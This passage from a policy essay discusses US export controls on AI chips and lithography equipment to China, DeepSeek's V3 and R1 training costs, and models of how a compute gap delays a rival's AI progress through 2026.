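Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that he would have liked to use the density measure in 2022 and to act earlier on HBM and equipment. The density measure would have stopped companies from using smaller chips to get around the controls from the start. BIS could have stopped the A800 in 2022 without a density measure, by making speed alone sufficient for control. The delay over HBM probably mattered more, because it gave Huawei two more years to buy memory that no Chinese company could make.

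### The scanners still reaching China

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the equipment controls still have a large gap. ASML shipped 129 argon fluoride immersion scanners in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of its immersion sales, or about 90 machines. ASML earned nearly $12 billion in China that year, more than a third of its revenue, which helps explain why the Dutch have been reluctant to tighten the controls further.

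Each scanner could in theory make 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of the most critical layers need two to four exposures each. From these figures, Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the machines bought in 2024 alone could support several million 7 nm wafers.

That is an upper limit, since it assumes that the scanners never stop and none of them make ordinary chips. It is also far more than Huawei needs to meet its 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies, which would take 160,000 wafers even at only ten working dies per wafer. Yet the same authors put China's current output at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. If both figures are roughly right, a shortage of scanners is not holding Huawei back at present. The tighter limits seem to be memory, packaging (the step that joins dies and memory into a finished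 module) and low yields.

The cost penalty has also shrunk. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as one in five of its chips work. Khan estimated in 2021 that a 16 nm threshold would mean a fivefold cost for China, and a 5 nm threshold less than a twofold cost. SMIC has moved China from the higher cost towards the lower one.

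Fedasiuk and Torres want regulators to judge a scanner by measurable features, such as its aperture and how accurately it aligns layers, instead of by the buyer's stated purpose. They also propose a presumption of denial for all of China, much as Khan did, and an end to ASML's servicing of the scanners already there. The servicing ban would probably take effect fastest, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. It would need Dutch cooperation, unless Washington used the foreign direct product rule against an ally.

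### Changes since January 2025

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It exempted the United States and 18 partners, limited total computing power for most other countries, and kept the presumption of denial for China. It also extended controls beyond hardware to the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had required a licence to sell the H20 to China, but in August it approved sales on condition that the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200, and Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Washington still permits them case by case. The H200's TPP is about 15,800,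 more than three times the 2023 limit, based on the speed listed in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

On 19 November 2026, BIS introduced a control on rented computing. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence for AI chips they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. In early December, congressional leaders were preparing to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, the generation after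 the H200, for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would press allies to stop selling and servicing immersion scanners in China. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says Germany, France and three other EU countries have backed the Dutch government's opposition to the MATCH Act.

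## DeepSeek and the dispute over algorithmic efficiency

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that it said had cost $5.576 million to train. V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and other leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek had trained it on H800s, chips Nvidia had adapted to comply with the 2022 rule. A month later the company released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. Critics of the export controls argued that better algorithms could make up for scarce chips, a possibility that had always been a weak point in the case for controlling compute.

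### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model's full training took 2.788 million H800 hours. Nearly all of that, 2.664 million hours, went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips for a little under two months and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each.

The number of operations follows from the size of the model and its data. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word). V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

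6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This averages about 340 trillion operations per second per chip over the pretraining hours, more than an A100 can perform on 16-bit numbers.

Several methods kept the bill down:

- V3 is a mixture of experts, a model with many parts of which only a few work on each token. It has 671 billion parameters in total, and using all of them every time would have taken 18 times as much compute.
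- DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which saves both time and memory.
- Its engineers arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating. They also saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips and needs heavy traffic between them. Both steps help on a chip with slow connections.
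- V3 keeps a compressed record of the text it has already read, so it needs less memory in inference.

The $5.576 million covers only the rental value of the chips during the official training of V3. DeepSeek points out that it excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of obtaining data.

R1 added a second stage of training to V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning that used problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, a program scored them, and training made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. An early version called R1-Zero rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, though o1 was well ahead on short factual questions. The extra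 training took 147,000 H800 hours, worth $294,000 at the same rental price and equal to 5 percent of the hours DeepSeek had spent on V3.

The number of chips DeepSeek owns is disputed. In a January 2025 essay for ChinaTalk, the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang wrote that DeepSeek had operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly had 50,000 H800s. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also gives a figure of 50,000 but, citing SemiAnalysis, describes it as a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion. The difference matters because Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 to China, so any H100s must have been smuggled. DeepSeek's own papers mention only H800s and A100s.

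### The case against the controls

If a developer can reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, a limit on chips has to be ten times tighter to have the same effect. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) goes further, arguing that the controls may be speeding up China's progress because they force Chinese engineers to find efficient methods, while American companies with plenty of chips have little reason to economise. Chinese engineers will still have those methods when China can make its own advanced chips.

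DeepSeek also published its techniques and released the parameters of both models. Chip controls do not prevent other Chinese companies from downloading these and building on them without paying for the training again.

Nvidia, which loses sales to the controls, said DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant", a remark Amodei quotes. If that is true, DeepSeek did not need smuggled chips to get close to the leading American AI companies, and stricter enforcement would not have stopped it.

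### The replies

Legal chips were good enough partly because the 2022 rule was flawed and did not cover the H800, which Heim and Huang write performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. They date the first real restrictions on AI chips to October 2023, when BIS extended the controls to the H800. Chinese data centres were still running on chips from before the restrictions, and Heim and Huang expected the shortage to appear when companies had to replace those chips or add more. Their account explains V3 well, but it becomes less convincing with every year that Chinese companies keep up.

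Amodei replies that V3 was no surprise. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about four each year, and that V3 trailed the American models of a year earlier by a factor of about two in compute. By these estimates, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost between a quarter and a ninth as much.

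Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and both of Amodei's factors are guesses. But published research supports an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, which would still predict a nearly sixfold saving. V3 seems to have been roughly on trend, though a Chinese company was the first to reach that level of efficiency.

The effect of scarcity is harder to assess. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Heim, points out that if a shortage of compute produced better ideas, small start-ups would lead the field. Developers also need spare chips to find efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, used A100s to test its approach to R1 on a smaller model before applying it to V3. The shortage probably pushed its engineers to reduce communication between chips, but that doesn't mean they made more progress overall than they would have with more hardware.

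Heim and Huang quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." He also estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute for the same result, because weaker training methods doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again. Liang was describing a lag in algorithms, the area where V3 supposedly showed China ahead, though Heim and Huang present it as a shortage of compute.

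Controls may also do more to limit how widely a company can offer a model than whether it can train one. AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 percent of their compute on running models for users, according to Heim and Huang. Models like R1 need more compute per answer because they write out long chains of reasoning. Developers also use finished models to produce training data for the next ones, so a shortage of compute for running models eventually slows training too. RAND therefore wanted Washington to restrict the H20 chip as well.

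### How long a compute gap delays the weaker side

Pilz, Heim and Brown set out the theory behind several of these replies a year before V3, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They distinguish two effects of a more efficient method. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For instance, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money, so the one with the most compute can still build the best model.

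A simple example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China and has just used all of it to reach some new capability. Both countries have the same algorithms, and better ones halve the compute needed every eight months. China has a tenth of the required compute at the start. The requirement falls to a half after 8 months, a quarter after 16 and an eighth after 24. It reaches a tenth after about 27 months:

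8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

At that point China has the capability, but the United States can use the new algorithms too and still has ten times as much compute. In this model, controls delay China's access to each capability but don't prevent it, and the United States keeps its lead as long as the compute gap lasts.

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 14 months. The delay varies a good deal within that range:

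| Gap in compute | Delay if requirements halve every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 10 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 25 times | 23 months | 37 months | 65 months |

The example assumes that neither side adds chips. If both double their compute every year, the gap stays tenfold, but China reaches the leader's original capability after about 16 months because its own compute is also growing. The example also assumes that both sides learn of new methods at the same time. Secret methods would lengthen the delay, while open models can shorten it to almost nothing because the weaker side can download them.

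The value of a lead also depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that some tasks have a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. Once the leader is close to the ceiling, extra compute improves its performance little, and others catch up. If a military use needs only one good-enough model, the controls may achieve no more than a two-year delay.

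V3 fits this model reasonably well. Amodei judged its performance close to that of American models 7 to 10 months older. If compute requirements halve every eight months, that lag corresponds to a compute gap of about 1.8 to 2.4 times. Amodei separately guessed that the large American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek.

### Whether smaller developers gain as much

The example also assumes that a new method is equally useful at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small language models. They removed or replaced later improvements to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

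The researchers then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers alone improved efficiency by a factor of 352. Changes that help more at larger scale made up 88 percent of the progress they could account for.

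If that pattern holds, the side with fewer chips gains less from each new method, and the delay is longer than the example suggests. A small laboratory may also miss the best ideas because they look unimpressive in small experiments. This is a good argument against the view that scarcity helps.

However, it probably applies more to universities and start-ups than to DeepSeek. V3 took about 250 times as much compute as the study's 2023 budget, and DeepSeek already uses Transformers, as its American rivals do. The study also extrapolates a long way from its largest models, which had 29 million parameters. It covers no innovations after 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind R1.

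*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a different explanation for the result: researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up at the time. If so, engineers with fewer chips might find methods that suit smaller budgets, much as Brookings expects.

### Chips and models in 2026

Two years after V3, the gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year while the United States kept far more chips. The first prediction was too bold, since the best Chinese models are very good but still trail the strongest American ones by some months. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, place China at the frontier of the global race and name GLM 5.3 and Kimi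 K3 among its recent open models.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye estimated the Chinese site's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips it probably contains.

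Horinger is far larger than the cluster that trained V3. If its chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s, which is doubtful, it could repeat V3's pretraining in about 33 hours. This is an example of the access effect, in that an American lead in data centres does not prevent China from doing anything that developers could do in 2024.

The gap in chip production is wider than the gap between these two sites. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as the shortage of high-bandwidth memory eases, but that its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times.

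A 25-fold gap should put China about three years behind, according to the table above. The observed lag is much shorter, for several likely reasons. Chinese companies use Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's, and rent others abroad. They can put a large share of their compute into one model, and they can learn from published methods and perhaps from the outputs of American models. The observed lag may also understate the real one, because American companies keep some of their best models private.

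China has enough electricity and buildings. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, against 56 in the United States, a much narrower gap than the one in chip production. In a paper he co-wrote in October 2025, Khan similarly compared the inputs to AI and treated chips as the main American advantage because China is strong in the others. In 2020 he had singled out hardware because governments could control it. DeepSeek's success partly supports his newer argument, because it is good evidence that China is strong in algorithms.

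DeepSeek's dependence on American chips is decreasing. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training is a harder test for domestic chips than inference, but the Chinese company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is plausible.

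Meanwhile, progress at the American frontier has sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

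This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute or better data. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and its spare compute in quick succession. Loss also does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out, so it would not capture any of the difference between V3 and R1.

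If the acceleration comes from better algorithms, its effect on China depends on who learns them. Published methods would help Chinese developers match today's American models sooner. OpenAI released its loss figures but not the methods behind them, and methods that stay secret would widen its lead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers still catch up eventually unless shared progress stops completely, though they could wait much longer than 27 months.
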